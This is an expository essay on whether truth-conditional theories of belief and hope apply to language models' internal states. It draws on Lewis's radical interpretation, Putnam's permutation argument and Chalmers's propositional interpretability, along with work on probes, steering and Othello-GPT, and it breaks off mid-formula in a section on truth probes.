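# Whether truth-conditional theories of belief apply to the internal states of language models

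## What it means for belief and hope to track the truth conditions of sentences

Philosophers use the term *propositional attitude* for a mental state such as believing, hoping, wanting or fearing that something is the case. A truth-conditional theory of such states explains what a person believes by what the world would have to be like for the belief to be true. Philosophers developed these theories for people, who can usually say what they believe. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also produce sentences that sound like statements of belief, and researchers can read and alter the numbers a model computes while it produces them. Whether the theories apply to those numbers depends on what the theories mean when applied to people.

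Anna and Ben are about to drive to work. Anna believes that the bridge is open. Ben, who has heard nothing either way, hopes that the bridge is open. Both descriptions contain the sentence "the bridge is open". On a common view, Anna's belief is true and Ben's hope is fulfilled exactly when that sentence is true.

The view is a commonplace drawn from several sources rather than one philosopher's doctrine. For belief, Stich (1983), in *Beliefs as Mental Sentences*, gives the example of Maggie, who thinks that Tibet has no pandas. She is right exactly when the sentence "There are no pandas in Tibet" is true. For hope, the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* states the condition in terms of the world instead of a sentence. It classes hoping with desiring, and a desire is satisfied if and only if things turn out as the person wants. John Searle uses "satisfied" for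 both belief and desire. On his account, as the course notes *The Basic Structure of Intentionality, Action & Meaning* summarise it, a belief is satisfied if and only if it is true, and a desire if and only if it is fulfilled. Moltmann (2018), in *Truth predicates, truth bearers, and their variants*, likewise treats "fulfilled" and "satisfied" as relatives of "true", and counts hopes among the things that generally have conditions of this sort. She adds that "fulfilled" applies to the attitude rather than the proposition, since people fulfil requests and break promises, but nobody fulfils a proposition.

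A *truth condition* is what the world must be like for a sentence or belief to be true. A *truth value* is whether it is true or false. Anna knows the truth condition of "the bridge is open", which is that cars can get across. She may be wrong about its truth value, and Ben doesn't know whether the sentence is true. Unrelated sentences can have the same truth value but different truth conditions. For example, if the bridge is open this morning, "the bridge is open" and "whales are mammals" are both true, though only the first depends on the bridge.

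### Telling a belief from a hope

Anna's belief and Ben's hope have the same truth condition, so something else must make hers a belief and his a hope. The usual answer is *direction of fit*, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to Elizabeth Anscombe and Searle, among others. A belief is supposed to fit the world, whereas the world is supposed to fit a desire or a hope. If the police shut the bridge at six, Anna has made a mistake and ought to change her mind, while Ben is unlucky but not mistaken.

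Beliefs about the future complicate this picture. If Anna believes that the bridge will open tomorrow, she too is waiting for the world to match what she has in mind, as Kissine (2007) observes of such beliefs in *Direction of Fit*. Kissine therefore separates a state's objective truth conditions from its conditions of satisfaction, which depend on how the mind presents what the state is about. A simpler approach is to ask whether the mental state or the world must change when the two don't match. If the bridge stays shut tomorrow, Anna's belief was wrong, so the belief must change.

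Direction of fit also shows up in what people do. According to the entry on belief in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, believing something typically disposes a person to act as if it were true. So Anna sets off for the bridge, while Ben checks the traffic report first. A full account of hope needs more than this, such as the condition that Ben is not already sure, but an experimenter could look for this difference in how belief and hope are used.

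### Explicit and implicit belief

The view concerns *explicit* attitudes, which the holder puts, or could readily put, into a sentence the holder accepts. A principle that Saul Kripke named Disquotation links accepting a sentence to believing something. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitude Reports* states it, anyone who sincerely, reflectively and competently accepts a sentence believes what the sentence expresses on that occasion. The occasion matters because accepting "I am hungry" does not commit Anna to what Ben expresses with the same words. The adverbs rule out liars, people who speak without thinking, and people who repeat words without understanding them. Sincerity, reflection and competence are each harder to establish in a chatbot than in Anna.

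Harman, in *Is There Mental Representation?*, draws the line between explicit and implicit belief differently. Almost everyone believes that 104 + 3 = 107, though few people have that particular sum anywhere in their minds. Harman calls such a belief implicit, meaning that the person's other beliefs obviously imply it but it isn't a real state of the person that could cause anything. It therefore fails the causal test, but it passes the sentence test because anyone who hears the question will give the answer at once.

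Harman then asks whether all beliefs might be merely implicit, a readiness to respond properly with no representation of the fact behind it. He doubts it because common sense treats beliefs as causes of what people do and he knows of no clearly better account, but he admits that this is little to go on. The worry is more serious for a machine that can answer almost any question, because merely implicit beliefs would produce correct answers on demand just as represented ones would.

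### A weak reading and a strong one

"Exactly when" can be read in two ways. On the weak reading, whatever makes "the bridge is open" true also makes Anna's belief true and fulfils Ben's hope, and whatever makes it false makes her belief false and leaves his hope unfulfilled. This implies nothing about what a belief is. The strong reading adds that Anna's state is a belief *that the bridge is open*, rather than a belief about the weather, because it has that truth condition. Two beliefs with the same truth condition would then have to be the same belief.

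The weak reading is hard to deny wherever there is a suitable sentence. Stich notes that, by common sense, it is unintelligible to say that John's belief is true but what he believes is false. The strong reading has trouble when two names refer to the same object. The ancient Greeks called the bright object in the evening sky Hesperus and the one before dawn Phosphorus, and both are Venus. Someone who does not know this may accept "Hesperus is a planet" and reject "Phosphorus is a planet". Both sentences attribute the same property to the same object, so the first cannot be true while the second is false. On the strong reading, this person therefore believes and disbelieves the same thing, even though she is not irrational and only lacks a fact about astronomy.

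The puzzle comes from Gottlob Frege's 1892 work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with Lois Lane, who believes that Superman is strong and that Clark Kent is not. Frege concluded that a name contributes not only the thing it names but also a *sense*, a way of presenting that thing, and that beliefs can differ in sense while agreeing in everything else. The weak reading is compatible with this, because if Venus is a planet, the belief that it is a planet is true whichever of its names someone uses to express it.

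Necessary truths raise a more serious problem. Let *W* be the set of all possible worlds, the complete ways things might have been. Let the truth condition of a sentence be the set *P* of worlds in which it is true. Jaakko Hintikka's analysis of belief, which much later work follows, represents everything Anna believes by a single set *B*, the worlds compatible with all of it. Anna believes the sentence if and only if *B* is a subset of *P*.

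A mathematical truth is true in every possible world, so for any such truth *P* is *W*. Since *B* is always a subset of *W*, Anna and everyone else believe every mathematical truth, including those no one has yet proved. Tancredi and Sharvit list this as a standing problem for Hintikka. The definition has two more awkward consequences. If Anna believes one thing, she believes everything that follows from it, because a subset of *P* is also a subset of anything that contains *P*. And if she holds two beliefs that contradict each other, as most people probably do, no world is compatible with both. *B* is then empty, and since the empty set is a subset of every set, Anna believes everything.

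The computer scientist Hector Levesque wanted a notion of belief that a program storing knowledge could use, and belief defined by complete worlds was unsuitable. *A Logic of Implicit and Explicit Belief* (Levesque 1984) distinguishes explicit from implicit belief. It replaces complete worlds with *situations*, in which a sentence may be true, false, neither, or both. Each agent has a set of situations and explicitly believes whatever is true in all of them. It implicitly believes whatever is true in all the complete and consistent worlds that fit those situations. Everything an agent believes explicitly it also believes implicitly, but not vice versa. For example, Anna can explicitly believe that the bridge is open, and that if the bridge is open the buses are on time, but believe only implicitly that the buses are on time until she draws that conclusion.

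Levesque's logic solves the problem of logical consequences but not the problem of Hesperus and Phosphorus. That problem comes from having two names for Venus, which are parts of sentences, and his logic deals only with whole sentences joined by words like "and" and "not".

### Sentences in the head

A more general reply is to give beliefs finer contents. As the philosopher Robert Stalnaker describes it, the most straightforward way to do this is to accept that the object of a belief is more finely divided than a truth condition, and to build semantic structure into it. "104 + 3 = 107" and "there is no largest prime number" are true in all the same worlds, but they have different parts, so believing one does not amount to believing the other. Structure alone doesn't solve the planet example if only Venus itself fills the slot for the name. The slot needs something else, such as one of Frege's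 senses or an actual word in the believer's head.

Jerry Fodor explained belief in terms of symbols in the head. Frances Egan, in *Propositional Attitudes and the Language of Thought*, breaks his thesis into two claims. The first is that to believe something is to stand in a certain relation to an internal symbol that means it. The second is that these symbols are built from parts, much as the sentences of a language are. The symbol is commonly said to sit in a "belief box", which means only that it is available for drawing conclusions and planning actions in the way that beliefs are. On this account, Anna's belief box contains a mental sentence meaning that the bridge is open, and Ben has the same sentence in whatever box holds hopes. The person who is confused about Venus has two mental names for it.

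In a 1978 paper, Hartry Field explicitly divided the explanation of belief into two parts. Someone believes that the bridge is open if they bear the belief relation to some internal sentence, and that sentence means that the bridge is open. Psychology has to explain the first part and a theory of meaning the second. Truth conditions have a secondary role in this account. The belief inherits its truth condition from the mental sentence, so the two are true together, but the sentence itself determines which belief it is. Fodor and Field can therefore accept the weak reading without the strong one.

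Fodor, Harman and Field differ over which language people think in. Fodor took it to be innate and common to the whole species, so that Aristotle and a modern Korean speaker who share a belief have the same inner sentence. Harman suggested, and Field tentatively agreed, that people think in something close to the language they speak. This view has difficulty accounting for the beliefs of babies and dogs, since they don't speak a language.

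Stich imagines opening someone's head and finding a tiny screen covered with English sentences. If the screen displayed only the text of Gibbon's *Decline and Fall of the Roman Empire*, no one would call the sentences beliefs. They would have to match what the person believes and change as it changes, so that "there is an elephant in front of me" appears when an elephant arrives and disappears when it leaves. They would also have to play a part in the person's thinking. If a surgeon removed the screen and the person thought and acted exactly as before, the sentences would only have been a record of the beliefs. Stich proposes testing this by covering up one line. If the person has been inferring "Sven loves pasta" from "All Italians love pasta" and "Sven is an Italian", then hiding the line about Sven's nationality should stop the inference.

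Stich then raises a harder problem. Otto speaks only German, but the sentences on his screen happen to be in English. "It's raining" appears whenever it snows. He opens his umbrella when the screen shows "It's snowing" and never when it shows "It's raining". The screen also contains the lines "Rain is white" and "In the spring, the flowers need plenty of snow". When he wants to express the belief that goes with "It's raining", he says "Es schneit". So when "It's raining" is on his screen, Otto plainly believes that it is snowing, despite the shape of the sentence.

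If we apply one code to everybody, we attribute the wrong beliefs to Otto. We could instead say that in his code the shape "rain" stands for snow, but if any code is allowed, the shape could equally stand for sleet or anything else, and there is no fact about what he believes. Stich concludes that the pattern alone cannot settle what an inner sentence means. The mapping from shapes to meanings must also respect something else, such as the inferences the sentence takes part in, and perhaps also what in the world causes it. Anyone who decodes a machine's internal states faces the same problem.

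### Three assumptions behind the claim

Anna and Ben make all this look easy, because they meet three conditions that need not hold elsewhere.

On this view, each belief or hope has a corresponding internal sentence, or at least a state that resembles one. Not everyone thinks a believer needs such a state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) describes Rudolfo, an alien who becomes a tax lawyer, a football fan and a Democratic Party activist. Nobody knows what is in his head, but it still seems natural to say that he believes a field goal is worth three points. *Dispositionalists* hold that belief just is such a pattern of actual and potential behaviour. Among those who think belief does require an internal state, some think the state is more like a map than a sentence. Moving a mountain on a map changes many distances at once, and no single sentence stands for the change.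 Others have suggested that networks of simple connected units, which include language models, represent things without building them up from parts as sentences do. Such a state might be accurate or inaccurate even if no single sentence expresses it.

Something also has to fix the truth condition, and *Three Views of Language* sets out the candidates. Public words may get their meanings from the beliefs and intentions of the people who use them, or from a private language such as Fodor's language of thought. Or the shared language may itself be needed to explain what individual people think. The choice makes little practical difference for Anna, since her belief is about the bridge on all these views. It could matter a great deal for a program, because it was trained on other people's sentences and its private beliefs are in dispute.

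Finally, whoever reports the attitude must share the holder's language or be able to translate it. Even two English speakers can fail to meet this condition. Drivers call a drawbridge open when cars can cross it, while sailors call it open when its deck is raised to let boats pass. A sailor who repeats Anna's words in the sailors' sense attributes to her nearly the opposite of what she believes. To report Otto's attitudes, an English speaker needs at least a German dictionary. Without a shared language or a dictionary, an interpreter has only behaviour and circumstances to go on, a situation philosophers call *radical interpretation*.

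### What a language model has inside

A language model works on *tokens*, which are words, parts of words or single characters. It turns each token into a list of numbers, often several thousand long, and passes the lists through a stack of *layers*. Each layer revises every token's list, drawing on the lists of earlier tokens. After the last layer, the model converts the final list into a probability for every token that could come next. The system picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process, so it produces a sentence such as "the bridge is open" one token at a time.

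A language model's *weights* are numbers that determine how each layer revises the lists of numbers it receives. Training sets the weights, and in ordinary use they stay fixed from one conversation to the next. The *activations* are the lists themselves, which the model computes afresh for each text. Philosophers distinguish beliefs that someone has stored from beliefs that are currently in mind. People roughly follow this distinction when they look for stored beliefs in the weights and current ones in the activations, though this assumes that the model has beliefs.

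Whether language models have beliefs depends a good deal on the theory of belief. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) considers theories in order of how much internal structure they require, from dispositionalism to representationalism (which includes Fodor's view). It argues that language agents, which are systems built around a language model, can have beliefs and desires on almost all of these theories. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) also takes a liberal view, on which a state counts as a belief because of what it does or how well it makes sense of behaviour. But it reports that a change of context easily changes what a model seems to believe, and that models readily take the description of a situation as an instruction to play a part in it. This makes it hard to establish from the text alone that a model sincerely accepts a sentence, as the Disquotation principle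 requires. Shanahan's *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) is more cautious about words like "believes", and urges people to keep reminding themselves how the systems work.

Researchers have two basic tools for looking inside a model. One is a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads some property off the activations. To build one for truth, a researcher runs a few thousand true and false statements through the model and saves the activation at one layer and one position for each, as a list of numbers **x**. The probe learns a second list **w** and a single number *b* such that **w** · **x** + *b* is positive for the true statements and negative for the false ones. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The researcher then tests the probe on new statements. If it still sorts them correctly, **w** picks out a *truth direction*, a direction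 in the space of activations along which true and false statements separate.

The probe gives a truth value, or the model's nearest equivalent of one. It can classify "the bridge is open" and "whales are mammals" together without detecting anything about bridges or whales. Classifying them also doesn't show that the model uses the difference between true and false sentences. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, say that research of this kind still lacks a shared theoretical basis, and propose conditions that an internal state should meet before anyone calls it a belief.

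*Steering* tests whether the model uses a direction. While the model is running, the researcher adds a multiple of the direction to the activations, so that **x** becomes **x** + *a***w** for a chosen number *a*, then runs the remaining layers and sees how the output changes. If steering along the truth direction makes the model treat a false statement as true, answering questions and drawing conclusions accordingly, then the direction plays some part in what the model does. This is the closest available equivalent to covering a line on Stich's screen. If a probe could read a direction accurately but steering along it changed nothing, the direction would be like the screen that the surgeon could remove without anyone noticing.

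## Interpreting a mind without a shared language

To find out what a model's internal states are about, a researcher has to get from numbers to meanings without assuming any of the meanings at the start. The philosopher David Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, set the same problem for a man he calls Karl. We know every physical fact about Karl over his whole history, such as how he moves and what light and sound reach him, and we know what would have happened if things had gone differently. We start out knowing nothing about what he believes, wants or means, and have to work it out from the physical facts.

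A solution specifies three things: Karl's beliefs and desires as expressed in our language, the same beliefs and desires as expressed in his, and the meanings of his sentences, above all their truth conditions. We could discover that Karl would use "ownsnay isyay itewhay" to express one of his beliefs without yet knowing that he believes that snow is white. We could also work out from his behaviour that he believes snow is white without knowing how he would say so.

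Lewis was asking how the physical facts about a person determine the mental ones. He was not proposing a way to study people, since nobody will ever have such complete data about anyone. He assumed that the physical facts determine the mental ones as far as anything does, so two physically identical Karls could not differ in what they believed, wanted or meant.

### The constraints on an interpretation of Karl

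On Lewis's account, we work out a person's psychology from the physical facts by using common knowledge about people, which he sorts into six principles. These include the principle of charity, under which Karl, the person being interpreted, should turn out to believe and want roughly what we think he ought to. His beliefs and desires should also give him good reasons for the movements his body makes. He and the people he talks to should try to speak truthfully and expect the same of each other. For example, if "Ionlay!" means that a lion is present, Karl should want not to shout it unless there is a lion, and should believe there is one when he hears someone else shout it. A finite and fairly simple set of rules should generate the meanings of all his sentences. Unless he has a reason to deceive or be secretive, the sentences he is disposed to utter should mostly be ones he believes.

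The remaining principle, Lewis's Triangle Principle, is close to the common view about Anna and Ben. If one of Karl's sentences has the same truth condition as one of ours, the two express the same thing, and Karl believes or desires it to the same degree whichever sentence we use to report him. Lewis adds that truth conditions must be rich enough, but leaves open whether they cover only the actual situation, nearby possible situations too, or all possible worlds. If they covered only the actual situation, any two true sentences would have the same truth condition, so Karl could not believe that the bridge is open without believing that whales are mammals.

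Under the principle of charity, we can interpret Karl as disagreeing with us. Lewis suggests looking for a single way of learning from evidence that would lead from our evidence to our beliefs and from Karl's evidence to his. We should then attribute to Karl the mistakes we would have made in his place. A language model's evidence is mostly text. If nearly all of that text repeated some mistake, this version of charity would favour attributing the mistake to the model, because a person who had read nothing else would make it too.

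In his *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation" (1983)*, Lewis decided he should have asked about Karl's kind and not about Karl alone. He compares Karl to a Texas Instruments 58C calculator that has a manufacturing defect. In normal 58Cs, a certain hardware state amounts to having the number 6099241494 in register 17. In the defective one, that state has different causes and effects, yet Lewis thinks we would rightly say that the calculator has the number in the register. Similarly, Karl might believe he is a fool because he is in the state that plays the role of that belief in most people, even if it plays some other role in him.

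A language model's kind might be all the running copies of one set of weights, every model from one training method, or language models in general, and it is hard to say which. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, suggest that the unit might be much narrower, with each conversation producing a separate agent that has its own beliefs and desires. This would explain why a model's behaviour changes so much with the prompt. Lewis accepted that Karl's attitudes are indeterminate to the extent that they depend on a choice of kind that nothing settles.

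### Starting from the sentences a speaker holds true

Donald Davidson, who named the problem in 1973, gave the interpreter much less to work with. Lewis describes Davidson as starting from Karl's beliefs as Karl would express them, roughly the sentences Karl holds true, and working out what those sentences mean. Suppose an interpreter who knows no German is trying to understand Otto. She notices that Otto holds "Es schneit" true when it is snowing near him and rarely otherwise, so she guesses that the sentence is true if and only if it is snowing near the speaker.

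Her guess depends on an assumption about Otto's beliefs. "Es schneit" could instead mean that the sky is clear, if Otto gets the weather wrong every time he looks up. The interpreter cannot check this, because she is still trying to learn the details of what Otto believes. Davidson concluded in *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974) that she must work out the meanings and the beliefs together. Charity, the assumption that Otto is mostly consistent and mostly right, makes this possible. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* treats the two parts of this assumption as separate principles, of coherence and of correspondence.

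Lewis doubted that this was enough. He thought Davidson gave too much weight to sentences as signs of belief, and too little to language as a social practice and to what people do when they aren't talking. He suspected that Davidson's problem, solved on its own, might have many very different answers.

Davidson's method starts from the sentences a speaker holds true. Nobody can simply observe which those are for a chatbot, though it seems a good subject because nearly everything it does is produce sentences. A chatbot writing a detective story, for example, will assert that the butler did it. Lewis describes a procedure for interpreting Karl that sets aside the cases where Karl seems to have a motive to deceive. To identify those cases, the interpreter needs a provisional view of Karl's beliefs, which is then revised repeatedly until it stops changing. With a chatbot, the interpreter would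 also have to set aside all the fiction and role-play, and could easily misidentify them.

### Whether thought or language comes first

Lewis preferred to work out Karl's beliefs and desires before the meanings of his words, treating his speech as just more behaviour. Speaks (2003), in *Three Views of Language & the Mind*, argues that this order is wrong for creatures that speak. On his communitarian view, the meanings of public words partly determine what a speaker believes. In an example he takes from Tyler Burge, two people are disposed to do all the same things, but "arthritis" means arthritis in one person's community and a disease of the joints and thigh in the other's. When they both say "I have arthritis", they express different beliefs.

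The disagreement matters a good deal for a system that has no public language. Othello-GPT comes close to being one. It is a small model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, such as "F5 D6 C3", with no description of the rules or the board. If thought comes first, the model's lack of English is no obstacle, and an interpreter has to discover what gives an internal state its content, then look for states that fit. If a private inner language comes first, the interpreter has to decipher it, as with the screen in Otto's head. If public language comes first, there may be much less content to find.

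Speaks supports this last point with the example of a dog digging in the back yard. The dog will chew a bone or a piece of raw meat if it finds one. It might believe that the yard contains a particular bone, some bone or other, either a bone or some meat, or just something pleasant to chew. Speaks thinks no fact makes one of these descriptions right and the others wrong. He then imagines a friend digging in the same yard who says it contains the largest source of crude oil in central New Jersey. If the friend is sincere, we know exactly what the friend believes, because he has accepted a sentence that we share with him. Speaks grants that the dog might have a definite thought for which English has no word, but he finds it more natural to say the thought itself is indefinite.

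On this view, an interpreter of Othello-GPT should expect rough contents at best. But Goldstein and Levinstein report that probes classified each of the 64 squares as black, white or blank from the model's activations, with an error rate of only 1.7%. That is much more precise than "something chewable in the yard", but it doesn't settle how to describe the state. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, point out that researchers get very different results if they label the squares by whether the piece belongs to the player to move instead of by colour. When Black is to move, "this piece is black" and "this piece belongs to the player to move" are true of the same pieces. When White is to move, the second description is true of the white pieces instead. So in half of all positions, either description could fit the model's states. To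 tell which fits better, a researcher has to compare positions with different players to move.

### Rival readings of the same sentences

W. V. Quine turned this sort of difficulty into a general argument. In his example, a linguist hears someone shout "Gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The word could mean "rabbit", but it could also mean "undetached part of a rabbit", because wherever there is a rabbit there are also undetached parts of one. Quine also argued that two complete translations of a language could fit everything its speakers are disposed to say and still disagree about whole sentences, which is importantly different from disagreeing only about words.

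Suppose Karl's language has two names, "North" and "South", and one predicate, "is open". On the ordinary reading, the names refer to the North Bridge and the South Bridge, and the predicate applies to open bridges. The North Bridge is open and the South Bridge is shut, so "North is open" is true and "South is open" is false.

A swapped reading makes "North" refer to the South Bridge and "South" to the North Bridge. It also makes "is open" apply to a bridge when the *other* bridge is open. "North is open" now attributes to the South Bridge the property that the other bridge is open, which is the case exactly when the North Bridge is open. A stone reading leaves the names alone but makes "is open" apply to stone bridges. As it happens, the North Bridge is stone and the South Bridge is steel. Here is how "North is open" comes out on each reading:

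| Which bridges are open | Ordinary reading | Swapped reading | Stone reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only North (the actual situation) | True | True | True |
| Only South | False | False | True |
| Both | True | True | True |
| Neither | False | False | True |

The ordinary and swapped readings match in every row, so they give the sentence the same truth condition. The stone reading gives both of Karl's sentences the same actual truth values as the other two readings do, but different truth conditions.

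The swap is a simple case of an argument by Hilary Putnam, which works for any number of things. Let *r*(*a*) be what the name *a* refers to, and let *F*(*w*) be the set of things that the predicate *F* applies to in possible world *w*. Let *p* be a permutation, a rule that assigns something to each thing and uses everything exactly once. On the new reading, *a* refers to *p*(*r*(*a*)), and *F* applies in *w* to exactly the things *p*(*x*) for *x* in *F*(*w*). Then *F* applies in *w* to the new referent of *a* exactly when *r*(*a*) is in *F*(*w*). "*a* is *F*" therefore keeps its truth value in every world, as does any sentence that combines such sentences with "and" or "not". PhilPapers' *The Model-Theoretic Argument* summarises a version in which "cat" might apply to cherries. Putnam used the argument against metaphysical realism and did not accept that reference is so indeterminate.

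The permutation doesn't undermine the claim that a belief is true exactly when the sentence that expresses it is true. Whichever bridge Karl's word refers to, his belief is true if the North Bridge is open and false if it isn't. But the permutation does make it uncertain which bridge he is thinking about. This is a problem for Fodor's theory, in which the meaning of an inner sentence comes from the meanings of its parts.

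Suppose nothing ruled out the stone reading, on which Karl believes that the North Bridge is stone. Then "the North Bridge is open" would express his belief no better than "the North Bridge is stone", and there would be no fact about what the world must be like for his belief to be true. An interpreter can't rule out the stone reading by comparing Karl's sentences only with how things actually are. She also has to see what Karl says when somebody shuts the bridge.

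Even that may not be enough, because different beliefs can explain the same behaviour when paired with different desires. Speaks notes that the dog's digging makes sense if it wants a bone and believes there is one in the yard. It makes equal sense if the dog wants to chew a lost copy of the Gutenberg Bible and believes that one, disguised as a bone, is in the yard. Speaks argues that adding more behaviour doesn't help by itself, since one can adjust the whole set of beliefs and desires to fit it.

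Lewis conceded that the truth conditions of whole sentences don't determine what the parts mean, and that when no interpretation fits every principle perfectly, several compromises may be equally good. But he refused to accept that two interpretations could both fit perfectly and still differ over beliefs, desires or truth conditions. He wrote that if someone proved they could, that would only show that we had not yet found all the constraints. He labelled this position "Credo", and it is more a declaration of faith than an argument.

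Later, in *Putnam's Paradox*, Lewis called Putnam's conclusion incredible and said the task was to find the mistake. He proposed that we prefer readings on which words refer to natural properties. Being open, for example, is a more natural property of a bridge than being such that the other bridge is open. In *The Price of Inscrutability*, Williams objects that good inference requires stability, and that someone who accepts that reference is indeterminate has to give up the link between valid forms of argument and the way people actually reason, which he considers too much to give up.

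### From Karl to a computer

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), David Chalmers proposes to do for AI systems what Lewis imagined doing for Karl. Davidson's interpreter starts from behaviour and Lewis's from physics, while Chalmers's starts from the computation: a model's structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history, together with relevant facts about its surroundings. Lewis's complete data about Karl were hypothetical, but a model's developers have most of the data Chalmers's interpreter needs.

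The goal is a *thought log*, a running record of a system's propositional attitudes. A simple log for a chess program might list the goal of winning, then a judgment, with 80% confidence, that moving the queen to f8 will win, then the goal of making that move. A complete log is probably impossible because anything that believes *p* arguably also believes "*p* or *q*" for every *q*, so the list would never end. Chalmers suggests recording only the attitudes active at the time, or the most important ones.

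Each entry has to specify both a content and an attitude. Detecting the concepts "kill" and "humans" in a model isn't enough, because both appear in "don't kill humans" as well as in "kill humans". Identifying a complete proposition isn't enough either, because a system that believes that banks often refuse loans to some group may be well informed, whereas a system with that outcome as a goal is dangerous.

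Researchers have made some progress in identifying the content of a model's internal states. Chalmers describes work by Feng and colleagues, who trained one probe to pick out names of people and another to pick out countries, then used a third to tell which name went with which country. Together the probes could recover propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy". But they work only for kinds of proposition that the researchers chose in advance, and they don't distinguish a belief from a goal.

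Chalmers wants to avoid arguing about whether machines have minds, so he allows *generalized* attitudes that do not require a mind. A thermostat can represent the temperature as 60 degrees, which is accurate if the room is at 60, and have 70 degrees as its goal, which is fulfilled if the room reaches 70. It therefore has something like a truth condition and a fulfilment condition without accepting any sentence. If a language model's states are like this, the truth-conditional part of the common view applies to them easily, but they need not be explicit beliefs or hopes.

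Even with full access to the computation, an interpreter may miss part of a belief's content. Lewis's postscripts discuss Pierre, who has heard of a city called "Londres" and believes that it is pretty. We say he believes that London is pretty. If that city had been Bristol, everything in his head could have been the same, but he would have believed that Bristol was pretty. Chalmers suggests giving the interpreter facts about the environment where possible. Otherwise, a log can use a description such as "the clear liquid around here" in place of "water".

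### What could tie an activation to the world

Philosophers have several theories of what gives an internal state its content, and Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models can satisfy the conditions of each. Some of these theories are better than others at ruling out the odd readings of Karl's sentences.

*Informational* theories interpret a state by what it reliably indicates. Fred Dretske held that a state carries the information that *p* only if, given the state and certain background conditions, the probability of *p* is 1. Others require only that the state make *p* more likely. A probe can test for this. If one of Karl's states is present when the North Bridge is open and absent when it is shut, that state carries information about whether the bridge is open but not about whether it is stone. But this test can't distinguish the ordinary reading from the swapped one, because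 the two are true in exactly the same situations.

It is also hard to explain mistakes in terms of correlation. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, apply a problem of Fodor's to machine learning. Suppose a state usually occurs when a dog is in view, but a horse in bad light also triggers it. The state might represent dogs and sometimes be wrong, or represent dogs-or-badly-lit-horses and always be right. Unless a theory gives grounds for the first interpretation, nothing counts as a false belief. Landau and Keren add that the problem gets worse with scale, citing a mathematical result by Gröger and colleagues that larger models offer more chances for accidental correlations.

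Causal theories are better able to rule out the swapped reading. If the North Bridge is what caused people to use the name "North", then the name refers to that bridge, even though a permutation would preserve every truth condition. Fodor tried to explain mistakes in a similar way. A mule with painted stripes can make someone think of zebras, but only because real zebras have that effect. A language model that reads only text has no such contact with zebras or bridges. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that a long causal chain still connects the model to zebras, because zebras cause people to write about them and that writing affects the model.

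Fodor also required a representation to affect what the system does. Othello-GPT meets this requirement. When researchers edited the activations that recorded the colour of a piece, the model's predicted moves changed to match the altered board. Chalmers notes that philosophers increasingly hold that content depends both on the information a state carries and on how the system uses it.

*Structural* theories compare the relations among internal states with the relations among things in the world, as one might compare a map with a city. In an experiment by Patel and Pavlick, GPT-3 was given grids of zeros with a single 1 and had to identify the 1's position. After examples of only northerly and easterly positions, it could also answer correctly for the south and west. It did equally well when the experimenters rotated all the directions. This is strong evidence that the model had learned how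 the directions relate to one another. It also shows a limit of structure, because the same pattern fitted the rotated world just as well. Goldstein and Levinstein accept that structure alone may not determine what a state refers to.

On *teleosemantic* theories, a state's content depends on its function. Toads have a state that responds to small, dark, moving things, and natural selection preserved it because it helped toads catch flies. Training might similarly preserve states in a language model that reduce errors in predicting text. A state that tracks bridges could survive because tracking them helps predict what people write about them. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) argues that function shouldn't be explained by history in this case, because AI systems are artefacts. It proposes that an internal component gets its function from what it contributes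 to the purpose for which people now design, deploy or use the system, even if nobody knows that the component exists. Similarly, the minerals that made Roman concrete last in seawater had a function in it, even though the builders didn't know about them.

This fits how engineers think, but it oddly implies that the same activation might mean different things in two identical copies of a model if one company used its copy to check facts and another used its copy to write novels. Lewis's assumption about the two Karls would then fail for models unless the interpreter's data also included what people want the models for.

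### When several interpretations fit equally well

*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?* (2026) raises the old worry about indeterminacy against Chalmers. If several incompatible sets of beliefs and desires satisfy every constraint on interpreting a system, there is no single stream of thoughts to record, and what goes into the log depends on choices the interpreter made beforehand. The paper offers two solutions. One is to give up the idea that attitudes are whatever the best interpretation attributes. The other is to justify constraints strict enough to leave only one set of beliefs and desires.

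Goldstein and Levinstein give some support to the first option. If beliefs are internal states with the right content and the right role, researchers have a great advantage with models, because they can inspect and alter everything inside. Friedman and Duede doubt that looking inside is enough, mainly because it may not reveal what attitude the system takes toward that content. Suppose Anna believes that the bridge is open, but she is driving someone to hospital and can't risk being wrong, so she plans her route as if it were shut. Philosophers call this *acceptance*, which guides action as belief does but changes with the stakes, whereas belief should change with the evidence. A probe that detected "the bridge is shut" at work in Anna's planning would not show whether she believed it or only accepted it. To tell belief from acceptance, a researcher has to vary the stakes and the evidence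 and watch what the system does. Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria for belief, which include accuracy and use, do not remove the problem, since Friedman and Duede think that many states would meet the criteria for both belief and acceptance.

Lewis had a more modest reply. Where several interpretations tie, we can attribute to Karl only what they have in common. This works well for the swapped bridges, because a log could still record a belief that is true if and only if the North Bridge is open, without specifying which bridge Karl has in mind. It works badly when the tied interpretations assign different truth conditions, as with the bone and the Gutenberg Bible, because the log would then have to omit what its readers wanted to know.

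## Internal signals that separate true statements from false ones

Researchers build truth probes to fill in the part of a thought log that records whether a model takes a given sentence to be true. On simple facts, such as which country a city is in, the best probes separate true sentences from false ones almost perfectly, but it is much harder to determine what the probes are detecting.

### Training and testing a truth probe

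Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on four open models by a fairly typical procedure. They label undisputed sentences, such as "The city of Paris is in France", 1 for true or 0 for false, and save each one's activation **x** at the final full stop, since only the last token can draw on everything before it. They then average the activations at a given layer to get a list **m**, and subtract **m** from each activation to remove whatever the sentences have in common. The probe's own list of numbers, **w**, gives each sentence a score *z*, which a standard formula turns into a probability *p* that the sentence is true:

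*z* = **w** · (**x** − **m**)

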